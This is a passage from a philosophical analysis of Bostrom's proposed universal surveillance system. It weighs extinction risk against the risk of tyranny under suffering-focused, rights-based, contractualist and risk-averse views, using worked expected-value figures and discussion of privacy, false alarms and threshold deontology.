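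| How bad misery is | Break-even ratio | Largest *b* acceptable when *a* is 5 points | Largest *h* at which survival is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = *g* | 2 | 2.5 points | 50% |
| *m* = 10*g* | 11 | 0.45 points | 9% |
| *m* = 100*g* | 101 | 0.05 points | 1% |
| *m* = 1,000*g* | 1,001 | 0.005 points | 0.1% |
| Lexical view | none | 0 | 0% |

The running example already fails this test at *m* = 99*g*. Without surveillance, humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, which includes a 1 per cent chance of surviving under tyranny, so *h* is about 1.1 per cent. The expected value is then 0.89*g* − 0.99*g*, slightly worse than extinction.

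Nobody has measured *h*, and estimates differ enormously. Althaus and Gloor restate the condition: preventing extinction is good only if the expected ratio of future happiness to suffering is higher than the weight one gives suffering relative to happiness. They report that prominent people in the effective altruism movement had privately estimated this ratio at a million to one. Someone who believed that could give suffering 100,000 times the weight of happiness and still want humanity to survive. Althaus and Gloor think the estimate is far too high, because such an extreme ratio would need an enormous amount of evidence, but they accept that the ratio is above one and plausibly well above it. The Center on Long-Term Risk paper therefore leaves the question open for people who give suffering moderately more weight than happiness, and the disagreement among them is mostly about facts.

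### Gloor on catastrophes that people survive

Gloor calls a view downside-focused if, given what we know about the world, following it mainly means making bad outcomes less likely. He estimates that a view qualifies if, under it, preventing extreme suffering is about 100 times, or perhaps 1,000 times, as important as creating the best possible happiness.

He then argues that people with such views should concentrate on the worst futures. Suppose that in a tenth of possible futures life on Earth continues much as it is now, and in another tenth a civilization spreads suffering across space. Lowering the chance of the second kind by one percentage point would prevent far more suffering than turning every future of the first kind into a paradise, because suffering spread across space would be on a much larger scale.

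Humanity can spread suffering through space only if it survives, so extinction would rule out the worst outcomes that humans could cause. Gloor concludes that, on suffering-focused views, reducing extinction risk from sources other than AI is an unpromising priority and may be harmful. He makes an exception for AI because misaligned systems could kill everyone and then settle space themselves, perhaps creating vast suffering as a by-product.

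But most catastrophes would leave survivors. Gloor puts the chance that a large biological or nuclear disaster would only delay the settlement of space at about 80 to 93 per cent. The effect on suffering then depends on whether the rebuilt civilization would be worse than ours. If the chance of recovery is 85 per cent and a rebuilt civilization has a chance *h*′ of ending in vast misery, a disaster leads to misery with probability 0.85·*h*′, compared with *h* without a disaster. Preventing the disaster therefore reduces expected misery if *h*′ is more than about 1.18 times *h*.

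A rebuilt world could easily be 18 per cent more prone to cruelty, since its founders would have lived through a collapse, but nobody can estimate such a difference that precisely. Gloor thinks the second civilization would more likely than not be worse, but tentatively judges that this does not outweigh the added risk from a more certain future in space. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, gives more weight to how survivors would shape the future. He argues that reducing the sources of extinction risk could still be good even if the future is worse than extinction, because the same measures prevent lesser catastrophes that would make the long-term future worse.

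Bostrom's system aims to stop devastation of every size, most of which people would survive. On views like Gloor's, the protection it offers therefore has roughly zero net value, so the verdict depends on the chance that the system is captured.

### Is survival good on balance?

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz take a more hopeful view of humanity's future. They expect future people to have values that we would endorse on reflection and the technology to act on them. They also address the fear that humanity would spread suffering, arguing that if humans died out, another species might settle the same region of space and treat its inhabitants worse. Humans might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere.

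The argument about other species works only if another species' civilization would cause more than 1/*p* times as much net suffering as ours, where *p* is the probability that such a species would settle space after human extinction. If that probability is 25 per cent, the civilization would have to cause more than four times as much. It would probably also start millions of years later and reach less of space, which makes the condition harder to meet.

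The argument about rescue depends on Brauner and Grosse-Holz's assumption that future people will spend 40 times as many resources on goals we would endorse as on goals directly opposed to them. A critic who accepts the rest of their estimate argues that the evidence supports a ratio of at most 10 to 1, because people who want to help may do so by creating more life, including more life that suffers. At that ratio, humanity would cause more suffering than it relieved. Pilz, Bergman and colleagues also argue in a reply that reducing extinction risk could be negative in expectation. The Sentience Institute lists the nature of digital minds among the considerations that could point either way.

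Defenders of survival have another argument for people who are undecided. If humanity survives, later generations can think for longer and stop if they decide that suffering matters most. DiGiovanni answers that futures with vast suffering tend to be ones in which careful, humane people have lost control, so the option to stop would be missing when it was needed. This reply is especially strong in the case of surveillance, because a captured system would take the decision away from later generations, and a free society under constant observation might find it harder to change its mind.

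### Why these authors do not favour extinction

Suffering-focused authors who doubt the value of humanity's survival still argue against hastening extinction. Gloor thinks morality includes respect for other people's goals as well as concern for their suffering, and most people want humanity to continue. He also warns that nothing good can result if people sabotage each other's work whenever they disagree about values or forecasts. Althaus and Gloor recommend that people who want to reduce s-risks cooperate with those who want to prevent extinction, since both groups would lose if people who cared about neither goal controlled the future.

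Moral uncertainty supports the same conclusion. Someone who is fairly confident that suffering outweighs everything else may be wrong, and extinction cannot be undone. Extinction would also kill everyone alive, a terrible harm on almost any view. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* counts 7.6 billion premature deaths.

Most attempts to end humanity would fail, and a failed attempt could leave a violent world with worse politics and less scrupulous people, which is the outcome a suffering-focused person most wants to avoid.

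These reasons count against causing extinction. They are weaker as reasons to build the Panopticon, because someone who declines to build it can still support vaccines and controls on DNA synthesis, which carry much less risk of tyranny. But they rule out welcoming extinction as a side effect of not building it.

### Surveillance against cruelty

Surveillance might also reduce extreme suffering. If it prevented more of this suffering than it risked causing, *b* would be negative, and even a lexical view would favour it.

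Surveillance could reduce suffering most directly by preventing ordinary crime. People torture, enslave and abuse others in private, and a system that saw inside every home could stop much of it. Suppose it spared one million people a year from extreme suffering, or 100 million over a century. Suppose it also raised the probability of a tyranny by one percentage point, and that this tyranny would rule ten billion people a century and torture one in a thousand of them. The added risk would then produce 100,000 expected victims for each century the tyranny lasted, so it would have to last a thousand centuries to cancel the benefit. If the regime made every subject suffer as badly, one century would be enough. The verdict therefore depends heavily on whether the tyranny would inflict extreme suffering on a few people or on everyone. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a suffering-focused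 person can't dismiss present victims merely because the future is larger.

Rulers are another source of misery. Althaus and Baumann, in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that people with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits often rise to power and do great harm. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims, and Hitler repeatedly watched a film of the hanging of men who had plotted to kill him in 1944. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that their evidence on how such leaders affect the long-term future is fairly weak. Their worst case is a sadistic ruler who uses advanced technology to gain lasting control of the Earth. They class this as an s-risk because nobody would be left to restrain him.

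Althaus and Baumann propose developing tests for these traits that candidates cannot cheat, and using them to screen future leaders much as governments now vet officials for secret work. Interviews and questionnaires are easy to fool, and candidates may have charmed or bribed the colleagues who vouch for them. The Panopticon's continuous record of how candidates had treated people would be harder to fake, so it might provide the kind of test Althaus and Baumann want.

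But in the same paper, Althaus and Baumann explain why this might fail. The most dangerous people have enough self-control to hide their traits, and someone who knew he was always being recorded would have a strong reason to behave. Althaus and Baumann also warn that governments could falsely label political opponents as psychopaths. They note that malevolent traits may be more common among political leaders than in the general population, partly because people who have them want power. Control of a system that watched everyone would especially attract such people. If one of them became ruler, his own cruelty would probably be legal, and the officers monitoring the system would work for him.

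In the standing example, the risk of tyranny without surveillance is 1 per cent. If surveillance prevented half of the tyrannies that would otherwise occur, it would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk. Capture might add 0.2 points, and the extra survival about 0.04, because some rescued futures also become tyrannies. The risk would then fall by about a quarter of a point, and every suffering-focused view that considers only these outcomes would support the system. If capture added a full point, as Caplan's warnings about world government make easy to believe, the risk would rise and these views would oppose the system. Surveillance can remove at most the original one point of risk, but there is no similar limit on how much it can add.

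Althaus and Baumann also recommend democracy, checks and balances and less political polarization. These measures make it harder for a cruel person to win power, and they do not create a new tool for him to use if he succeeds.

### Imposing a risk for someone else's benefit

Knutsson argues for caution without adding up happiness and suffering. He draws on the ethics of risk, which studies when people may expose others to danger. He finds it especially hard to justify imposing a risk of great harm on someone who has not consented and does not stand to gain. In his view, the risk is even harder to justify if the decision-maker is the one who benefits, or if the benefit is pure, meaning that it does not reduce anything bad.

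He illustrates this with a drive to hospital. A driver may go a little faster than usual, slightly endangering pedestrians, to save an injured passenger from chronic pain. It would be wrong to take the same risk only to make someone else's pleasure more intense.

The happy lives that would follow humanity's survival are pure benefits in this sense, since nobody suffers by not being born. The victims of a tyranny would also never have had a chance at the good lives that motivated the risk, because a free future and a tyrannical one would contain different people. Future people cannot consent to the risk either. And if the present generation built the system partly to save itself, it would be exposing its descendants to torment for its own advantage.

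Knutsson concludes that people should generally limit extinction prevention to measures that reduce, or at least do not increase, the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. Bostrom's system fails this test whenever *b* is positive. A careful early system would pass if it made a worse one less likely. Measures such as avoiding great wars would also pass. Knutsson doubts that happiness has positive value, but his argument doesn't depend on that, so a person who values future happiness could accept it.

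The weakest point in applying the argument to surveillance is the idea of a pure benefit. Preventing extinction also saves billions of people from dying, often painfully, which makes the builders more like the driver with an injured passenger. Knutsson accepts that these deaths matter and treats them like deaths in any other disaster. Preventing them can justify some risk to others, but in his example the danger to pedestrians rises only slightly and the passenger has a good chance of being helped. Doubling the chance of permanent tyranny to 2 per cent is a much larger imposition, especially if the tyranny would affect every generation after ours.

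Another difficulty is that doing nothing also leaves people at risk. If surveillance would have prevented some tyrannies, their victims could complain that nobody built it. Knutsson suggests that failing to act may sometimes be less serious than creating a risk, but he doesn't rely on this.

The rule may also prohibit too much. Any measure that saves humanity, including a vaccine, allows later generations to exist, and some of them may suffer terribly. If that counts as increasing the risk, the rule forbids almost all extinction prevention whenever *h* is above zero, unless the measure also makes the future safer. Knutsson accepts part of this, saying that perpetuating a species enables the suffering of those born later. A narrower version would count only the dangers that a measure itself creates, such as capture. It would allow the vaccine and still forbid the Panopticon, but its defenders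 would have to explain why people who build a dangerous system bear more responsibility for its victims than people who merely keep humanity alive.

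## Rights-based views

Rights-based views, like Knutsson's warning against endangering some people to benefit others, start from what people owe each other, regardless of the total benefit or harm. Utilitarian and suffering-focused views judge the Panopticon by the futures it makes more or less likely. Someone who believes in rights must also judge whether the system is acceptable on an ordinary day, when no attacker appears and no official abuses it.

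### An ordinary day under the system

The most familiar objection is that constant recording takes away people's control over who knows what about them, but this control is hard to define. On a simple definition, your right to privacy is a right to choose whether other people learn something about you. As a counterexample, Menges (2024), in *The right to privacy and the deep self*, describes a housemate who secretly tampers with an email service so that your friends abroad cannot read your message telling them you have fallen in love. The housemate has taken away your choice, but nobody has learned anything, so he does not seem to have infringed your privacy. Menges thinks the case also refutes the view that privacy is a right to decide whether information stays concealed, which is close to the "Negative Control" that Mainz and Uhrenfeldt defend in *Privacy Rights, and Why Negative Control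 is Not a Dead End* (2021).

His own proposal is that other people must not make personal information about you flow unless the flow expresses your "deep self" and does not conflict with it. He defines the deep self as your stable desires for things you want for their own sake. He avoids a more intellectual definition, such as one based on considered judgements about your own desires, because three-year-olds have privacy rights too.

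On this account, the Panopticon would wrong some people and not others, depending on what they care about. Someone who wants above all to be safe and doesn't much mind being watched might suffer no infringement, while someone who treasures solitude would suffer one whenever the tag was on. Even if 99 per cent of humanity welcomed the system, the remaining 80 million people would still have a complaint.

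Sorell, in *Bulk Collection, Intrusion and Domination*, ties privacy to access rather than control. He thinks the mass collection of telephone records by American and British intelligence agencies was not very intrusive, since it mostly meant matching numbers by computer. He judges intrusion by whether anybody gets into one of three protected zones: the body, the home and the mind. He ranks the mind highest, because people need to work out what they believe without declaring it, and he values the home partly as a place to try out opinions on friends first. Bostrom's tags would enter all three zones, recording speech and images in places such as the kitchen and the bedroom, but software would do nearly all the watching and listening. If only human attention counts as access, the system intrudes on the people whose feeds an officer opens, but if the wrong is loss of control, it may wrong almost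 everybody. Philosophers have not settled which account is correct, and Aarhus University's *New article by Molly Powell* (2025) summarises Powell's view that they seem no closer to agreeing.

Republican political philosophers, notably Philip Pettit, hold that a person is dominated, and so unfree, whenever somebody else could interfere with her at will, as a slave is even under a kind master. On this view, the Panopticon could be objectionable even if no officer ever looked, because it would put everyone within reach of whoever controls it. The objection depends on whether courts, published rules and independent inspectors really constrain the controllers. Sorell finds a modest amount of domination in the telephone programmes because governments kept so much about them secret that even legislators with security clearance could not scrutinise them properly, whereas Bostrom's system would at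 least operate openly.

The republican complaint changes how the risk of tyranny is counted. In the running example, surveillance adds one percentage point to the chance of capture. But if the safeguards depend on people who could switch them off, everyone is at those people's mercy from the first day, both in the 93 per cent of futures that turn out well and in the 2 per cent that don't.

Campaigners more often object that the system treats everyone as a suspect. In IPS's *Live Facial Recognition Treats Everyone as a Potential Suspect* (2025), a campaigner from the British group Big Brother Watch makes this charge against police cameras in London. A judge made the same objection in a separate opinion in the European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*. The judge called a society built on such monitoring "more akin to a police state than to a democratic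 society", and would have allowed surveillance only of targets identified in advance on reasonable suspicion. The court's majority, however, accepted the bulk interception of communications in principle, provided it was subject to strong safeguards.

Hadjimatheou argues in *The Relative Moral Risks of Untargeted and Targeted Surveillance* that watching everyone often stigmatises people less than watching a selected few, because stigma comes from being singled out. Speed cameras and airport scanners check everybody, so they don't mark anyone as a suspect, whereas a police officer who pulls one passenger from the queue signals to the others that something is wrong with that person. If Hadjimatheou is right, Bostrom's cheaper variant, which tags only "individuals of heightened concern", would intrude on fewer people but wrong each of them more.

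Hadjimatheou also thinks that watching everyone is easier to justify when it enforces the rules of one activity, such as driving, than when it enforces the criminal law in general. Bostrom's system has features of both. Its purpose is to enforce a single rule that nearly everybody accepts, the ban on mass destruction. But the tags record everything, and he expects the system to pay for itself through ordinary policing. A version that ignored crimes such as burglary would be easier to defend, but it would lose the savings from policing them.

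Consent would answer most of these complaints, but the system cannot get it. Lundgren (2021), in *Why Extending Actions Through Time Can Violate a Moral Right to Privacy*, argues that people who go out in public implicitly consent to being seen, but not to being stared at. The tag is closer to staring, and it also monitors people at home. Implicit consent also requires some way to refuse, and a system that must cover everyone cannot offer one. A vote might provide a weaker substitute for consent. Himma, in *Privacy Versus Security*, describes a right that others not seek certain information about you without your consent "or some other legitimate authorization", so a fair law might be enough. It would bind the minority who voted against it, as all laws do. It would also bind people born later, who could repeal it only if the system had left them free to campaign.

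### A thousand innocent people for each plotter

A preventive surveillance system must also act on what it sees. Software that wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand would raise about a thousand false alarms for each of the world's 8,000 plotters. Much better software would not remove the problem. Schneier (2012), in *Criminal Intent Prescreening and the Base Rate Fallacy*, quotes a similar calculation for FAST, an American scheme for spotting travellers with criminal intent. If one person in a million were a terrorist and the scheme were 99.99 per cent accurate, it would still accuse about 99 innocent people for every terrorist it found.

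Bostrom predicts that after a few great cities had been destroyed, there would probably be strong public support for locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. He does not endorse the policy. With 8,000 plotters, it would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. If surveillance software flagged a thousand innocent people for every plotter, officers would reach this ratio by correctly clearing nine in ten of them. Each person still in custody would then have about a 1 per cent chance of being guilty.

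*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) shows how a rule that looks very cautious can produce numbers like these. Suppose a system checks everyone for 1,000 suspicious signs, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of showing, and flags anyone who shows at least 15. The chance that an innocent person shows 15 particular signs is about 1 in 3 × 10³⁴. But any 15 signs trigger a flag, and the average innocent person shows five. The rule therefore flags about 226 innocent people in every million, or 1.8 million worldwide, which is again more than two hundred for each plotter.

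Collecting more data leads to more false alarms unless operators raise the threshold. With 2,000 signs and the same threshold of 15, Pollanen's method gives a false-alarm rate of about 8 per cent, or some 670 million people. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but also miss more real plotters.

His model also weakens the claim that watching everyone burdens everyone equally. In Boston Review, the legal scholar William Simon argues that broad electronic surveillance is fairer than targeted policing because everyone bears it, and that people are more likely to protest against abuses that affect them all. But if the members of one group innocently show each sign 1.5 times as often as other people, perhaps because of where they live or work, the system using the rule with 1,000 signs flags them about 45 times as often. Everyone would wear a tag, but a few neighbourhoods would get most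 of the visits. Simon would answer that outsiders can inspect an electronic rule for bias but can't inspect a police officer's hunches. That is true of a red-light camera, but much less true of software that has learned from examples to classify people's hand movements.

The response to a flag matters as much as the number of flags. In Bostrom's sketch, an officer opens the feed and perhaps asks a question. Someone who believes in rights might accept eight million brief intrusions of that kind, but detention is harder to accept. Hadjimatheou notes in a later paper that critics now accuse surveillance of eroding the presumption of innocence. Strictly, that presumption is a rule about punishment, so a camera does not breach it. But locking people up when 99 in 100 of them have done nothing abandons it altogether. Those prisoners would lose their freedom for everyone else's safety, and a major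 purpose of rights is to prevent that.

### Whether there is a right to privacy at all

Persson and Savulescu, in *The Irrelevance of a Moral Right to Privacy for Biomedical Moral Enhancement*, reject the premise that watching people infringes a right to privacy. They understand such a right as a claim that other people not acquire certain true beliefs about you. But people with their eyes open acquire beliefs whether they choose to or not. Duties concern what people can choose, so Persson and Savulescu conclude that nobody can have a duty not to acquire a belief.

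They add a thought experiment about the Christian God, who knows everything and is morally perfect. If people had a right to privacy, God would constantly infringe it and so could not be perfect. Since the idea of such a being seems consistent, they infer that the right does not exist.

Persson and Savulescu ask how the mere passage of time could create a right. Lundgren answers with an example in which a gust of wind blows a woman's clothes away. A passer-by who sees her for a moment has done nothing wrong, but one who keeps looking does so by choice, learns more about her, and harms her by treating her as an object. Time matters here because a longer look adds information and harm to which she never consented. In a later reply, *God and the Possibility of a Moral Right to Privacy* (2025), Lundgren denies that God's knowledge conflicts with the right at all. Whoever is correct, the thought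 experiment about God has little bearing on a monitoring station, whose staff would be neither perfect nor all-knowing.

Even if Persson and Savulescu are right to deny a right to privacy, this permits less surveillance than it appears to. They allow that the means of learning something can violate people's rights, and they assume for the sake of argument that people have rights over their bodies and property. Forcing someone to wear a device around her neck and to have sensors in her house would infringe both.

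They also defend laws against stalking. Someone who follows a stranger for weeks almost always has a purpose, and the stranger would probably reject it, so the state may ban the following to prevent what it might lead to. They compare this to restrictions on owning weapons, which can be justified even though merely owning a weapon wrongs nobody. By the same reasoning, the law has good reason to limit who may hold a permanent record of everybody's life, since such a record can be used as a powerful weapon.

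Defenders of surveillance have a stronger argument if they accept the right to privacy but hold that security comes first. Himma thinks that no amount of good consequences can justify infringing a right, but that a more important right can. A psychologist should break a patient's confidence if that is necessary to prevent a murder, but not to prevent a petty theft. The philosopher Henry Shue argued in *Basic Rights* (1980) that nobody can fully enjoy any right if other people can credibly threaten to kill or beat her for exercising it. Simon describes a "warming effect", in which good law enforcement makes people more willing to speak and act because they no longer fear private violence.

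If bombs that could destroy a city were easy to make, this argument would be convincing, because privacy would be worth little to people who could be killed at any time. The argument is weaker at the level of risk in the standing example. Five percentage points over a century is about one chance in 2,000 each year, and most people already face a higher yearly risk of dying from ordinary causes without finding their rights meaningless. The argument can also be used against surveillance. Shue counted some liberties as basic for the same reason as security, since people who cannot resist their government have no dependable protection against it.

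Himma limits the argument to genuine conflicts between privacy and security. He doubts that letting investigators read library records makes anyone safer, since terrorists are too careful to borrow incriminating books, and there is no reason to sacrifice privacy for a measure that adds no security. By that standard, defenders of the Panopticon must show that *a* is still well above zero once vaccines, DNA screening and the other milder measures are in place.

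### When the stakes are extinction

Even if watching everyone infringes people's rights, it might be justified. Himma and Menges both distinguish infringing a right, which circumstances may justify, from violating it, which is always unjustified. Menges gives the extreme example of strangers reading your emails, which might be justified if it were the only way to prevent doomsday. Few people would disagree when only privacy is at stake. It is harder to say whether preventing doomsday would also justify graver wrongs, such as jailing the innocent, and whether a small chance of preventing it is enough to justify an infringement.

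Some philosophers hold that a few rights are absolute, so that nobody may torture or kill an innocent person even to save the world. Himma doubts that any right is absolute and is confident that privacy is not. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is the best-known modern defence of rights as limits on how people may treat each other. In a footnote, Nozick asks whether these limits are absolute or whether people may breach them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", and says that he hopes largely to avoid the question. Human extinction is about as clear a case of such horror as anyone could construct, so Nozick leaves open whether people may breach rights to prevent it, and Bostrom's argument depends on the answer.

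Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the better outcome. Under threshold deontology, such an act is wrong only until enough is at stake. Critics ask why a government that may jail an innocent person to save a million lives may not do so to save 999,999. The lack of a sharp boundary may not defeat the view, since nobody can say exactly how many grains make a heap either. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander raised a worse difficulty in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000). If the number of people in danger is one short of the threshold, someone could make the forbidden act permissible by endangering one more person, and then use it to save everyone.

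If a state may watch everybody once the danger passes some threshold, it could gain that permission by neglecting its vaccines and laboratories. To avoid this perverse incentive, the threshold should count only the danger that would remain after the state had done everything it could without infringing rights.

Many defenders of a threshold let it rise with the gravity of the wrong, so that reading a message requires less justification than detention, and detention less than torture. The legal scholar Christopher Wonnell questions whether a mathematical function is the right way to think about the threshold, because moral judgements often change abruptly and following a rule is meant to feel different from consulting a scale.

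The threshold is even harder to apply when the benefit is uncertain. In the standing example, people give up their privacy for a 5-point cut in the chance of extinction, so in about 95 futures out of 100 their sacrifice makes no difference to whether humanity survives. If the threshold can be met only when rescue is certain, nothing will meet it, and most quarantines and evacuations would be wrong too. If it is set in expected lives saved, the cut counts as 400 million lives (5 per cent of eight billion), which easily meets any plausible threshold. A threshold deontologist who reasons this way will agree with a utilitarian about almost every large risk, including those whose probabilities are guesses.

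A middle course is to compare the expected benefit with the number of people burdened. Saving an expected 400 million lives by surveilling eight billion people works out to one life for every twenty people. Many people would let the police read twenty strangers' messages to save a life, but far fewer would let them jail twenty innocent people to do it.

*D4.10 Synthesis report from WP4*, a European research report on the ethics of surveillance, makes the justification for surveillance depend on the size and imminence of the threat, and requires more justification for prevention than for prosecution. Bostrom's proposal fits this standard badly. A black ball would be as large as a threat can be, but it is not imminent, since nobody has drawn one. A rule that required imminence would permit the Panopticon only after a black ball had been drawn, when by Bostrom's reasoning it may be too late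 to start building.

A count of the rights at stake should include those a tyranny would take away. Raising the chance of a regime over eight billion people by one percentage point means an expected 80 million more subjects in each generation. If a life under total control is as grave a wrong as a murder, then after five generations these expected wrongs outnumber the 400 million killings prevented. The number of killings prevented does not grow in this way, because extinction violates no rights of the people it prevents from being born. Nozick would reject this calculation. He called the approach a "utilitarianism of rights", and thought that a right forbids me to wrong one person even to stop others from committing more wrongs of the same kind.

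Absolutists cannot avoid probability either. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save them only by shooting him. You may shoot if he means to kill them, but an absolute ban on killing the innocent forbids it if he is innocent, and you cannot be sure which he is. If the slightest chance of innocence forbids shooting, almost nobody may ever use deadly force to defend others. Suppose instead that the ban applies only when the chance of innocence exceeds 5 per cent, and that two such skiers are on different slopes, each with a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. You may then shoot either one, but not both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is almost 8 per cent.

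A surveillance system raises the same problem across thousands or millions of arrests. If absolutists judge the policy as a whole, they must reject it, because it is practically certain to imprison somebody innocent. By the same standard, every country would have to close its criminal courts. Absolutists can avoid this by judging each arrest separately, but they then accept that careful officers will still imprison some innocent people. On either approach, detaining people with a 1 per cent chance of guilt is wrong. A ban on watching people is harder to derive, since watching is not the kind of act that absolutists usually prohibit.

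Some consequentialists defend similar bans for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes theories that judge rules by their consequences and acts by the rules, partly to avoid endorsing the killing of innocent people for a better outcome. Such a theory could prohibit universal surveillance on the ground that governments tend to abuse it, but the prohibition would be only as strong as the evidence of that abuse.

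### Whose complaint is strongest

Contractualism compares people's claims without adding them together, so a billion small complaints do not combine into a large one. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and each person may object only on her own behalf. Merely possible people have no complaint about never being born, so contractualism gives no weight to the astronomical numbers behind the total utilitarian argument.

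The method can still favour surveillance. Johann Frick argues in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) that when nobody knows who will suffer from a policy, we should compare the prospects it gives each person beforehand. He imagines a million children who will die of a virus without a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a lasting disability. Another would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete protection and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Frick thinks doctors may use the second vaccine, though about a thousand children would probably die, because it gives every child the better prospect.

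For someone alive today with forty years left, the system would cut the chance of dying in an extinction by about two percentage points and raise the chance of seeing a tyranny begin by about 0.4 points. On these risks alone, she should accept the system unless a year under the regime would be more than four times as bad as an ordinary year is good. She also has to weigh forty years of wearing a camera against the gain. Lesser disasters strengthen the case for the system. If a catastrophe that killed 15 per cent of people were ten times as likely as extinction, it would add 1.5 times as much to her risk of death as extinction does, on top of the risk from extinction itself.

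In the "easy nukes" world, 8,000 plotters who each destroyed a city of a million people would kill everybody. Jailing a hundred innocent people per plotter to prevent this would give each person a one in 10,000 chance of wrongful imprisonment, which is a far better prospect for everyone. But Frick does not think that improving everyone's prospects is always enough to justify a policy. He holds that when a policy unfolds in stages, each stage must be permissible in its own right, and at the moment of arrest, the particular person being detained gains nothing from his own detention. Universal surveillance passes this test more easily because it never reaches a point at which the state knowingly sacrifices one person for the rest.

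The same method gives weight to the victims of a later tyranny, who would be real people with their own complaints. Someone born in the next century, after the danger has passed, gains nothing from the lower chance of extinction, because she exists only if humanity has survived. But among futures in which humanity survives, surveillance raises the share under tyranny from 1 in 90 to 2 in 95, about one percentage point. Suppose she would otherwise have eighty good years. If the regime made her life worth nothing, her expected loss from this increase would be 0.8 of a good year. If it made her life as bad as it would otherwise have been good, her expected loss would be equivalent to 1.6 good years.

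The person alive today gains an expected 0.4 of a year, because the system cuts the chance of a death that would take twenty years on average by two percentage points. The future person has the stronger complaint when the two are compared one to one, so contractualism counts against the system without appealing to large numbers. This result assumes that future victims' objections carry the same weight as those of people now alive, and it would fail if the tyranny were mild or if *b* were below about half a percentage point.

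A defender of surveillance could invoke the Non-Identity Problem and reply that a person born under surveillance has no complaint, since in a free world she would never have been born. Believers in rights have an answer that person-affecting views lack. A child born into slavery has a complaint against slavery even if her parents met only because a master bought them both. Likewise, what rulers do to a person born under surveillance is wrong however she came to exist. But it is less obvious that her complaint extends to the people who built the system long before.

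### Builders who foresee capture

Many rights-based views hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Declining to build the system allows attackers to kill, but building it does not fit neatly into either category. If a tyrant later captures the system and uses it to torture or silence people, the builders will have supplied the means without committing those abuses themselves.

TeachPrivacy's *Privacy in Authoritarian Times* (2026) describes privacy as a fundamental safeguard against authoritarian governments. If so, the builders of a ubiquitous surveillance system also take away a protection that belongs to other people, which looks more like doing harm than allowing it. They would then bear some responsibility for government abuses that this protection would have prevented.

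However, the builder's system leads to tyranny only if someone else freely decides to become a tyrant. Some people think this decision relieves the builder of responsibility for the victims. That defense is much weaker when the builder foresaw the decision, which is why we blame someone who leaves a loaded gun in a school. Bostrom warned about turnkey totalitarianism in the same article that proposed the Panopticon, so anyone who built it could not claim to be surprised. But the attackers whom surveillance is meant to stop also act freely, and people who refuse to build it have had just as much warning about them.

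The model can include this distinction by counting a harm that someone enables *w* times as much as a harm she merely fails to prevent. The break-even ratio then becomes *w*·(1 + *m*/*g*). With *m* = *g*, the actual ratio of 5 in the standing example falls below break-even once *w* exceeds 2.5. A private company asked to build the tags might reasonably use a weight that high. A government has less claim to it, because protecting people from murder is its job and it is not a bystander when it fails. But a government also has a duty not to endanger people itself, and here the two duties conflict.

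Precautions affect blame as well as risk. Builders who divided control among independent bodies, published the rules and set an expiry date could better justify their actions to later victims than builders who did not, even if the same usurper seized control from both. But even the careful builders could not honestly say that the danger was too small to consider, since in the running example they doubled it.

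### States that refuse

One country might keep its constitution and reject the tags. Bostrom compares such a state to a failed one and says that others would have grounds for complaint. He also notes that, for the purposes of the vulnerable world hypothesis, it would be enough if one dominant superpower could impose the protective scheme on everyone else in an emergency, and that this capacity need not work by fully legitimate means. He is describing what would stabilise the world and leaves aside whether it would be just, which is the main issue for a rights-based view.

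A state that refuses to adopt preventive surveillance attacks nobody, but it fails to stop attackers, and this wrong is easier to see if other people's lives depend on its help. A country of ten million would contain about ten of the world's 8,000 plotters. If each could destroy one city, the state's refusal might lead to the destruction of ten cities, which would be horrific, but civilization would survive. If any one of them could release a pathogen that killed billions, the refusal would undo the protection for which everyone else had given up their privacy. The case for coercing the state is therefore much stronger when a single attacker could cause a global catastrophe than when it would take thousands.

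Even then, other states may demand only the protection, and the refusing state can choose how to provide it. Bostrom himself allows for "whatever other mechanisms are necessary" to prevent misuse with virtually perfect reliability. A country might close its high-risk laboratories, ban private DNA synthesis or accept quarantine at its borders. Its refusal could also benefit outsiders by preserving a free country that they could compare with their own and escape to, which Caplan regards as an important protection against lasting tyranny.

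The timing of the demand also matters. Before anyone has drawn a black ball, a state that refuses is rejecting a precaution against an invention that may never exist, and its citizens can reasonably disagree with Bostrom about that possibility. Carrying out threats of force against them would mean killing or impoverishing people who have wronged nobody, to prevent something that others might one day do. After the discovery, sanctions and compulsory inspections would be much easier to defend as collective self-defence. A war to impose cameras on people who had voted against them would have to meet the threshold for killing innocent people, which is far higher than the threshold for watching them.

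## Risk-averse views

Two people can agree about how good each possible future would be and how likely surveillance makes it, yet disagree about whether to build the system because one of them is more risk-averse. Risk aversion gives extra weight to worse outcomes only while the outcome is uncertain, whereas extra weight on suffering applies even when everyone knows what will happen.

Caution takes several forms, and they don't all give the same advice about surveillance. In Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, a report on where to give money, researchers separate three attitudes:

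- Aversion to the worst outcomes is a special concern to prevent the worst states of the world, whoever or whatever causes them.
- Difference-making risk aversion is a reluctance to act in a way that may achieve nothing or do harm.
- Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of acting when the probabilities themselves are unknown.

### Weighting outcomes by rank

Pettigrew illustrates aversion to the worst outcomes with a birdwatcher, Sheila, who is choosing between two nature reserves. At one she is certain to see 49 new species. At the other she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has, and she thinks the two equally likely. The second reserve offers 50 species on average, and she enjoys every new species equally, so its expected value is higher. Many people would still choose the certain 49, and diminishing returns can't explain that choice.

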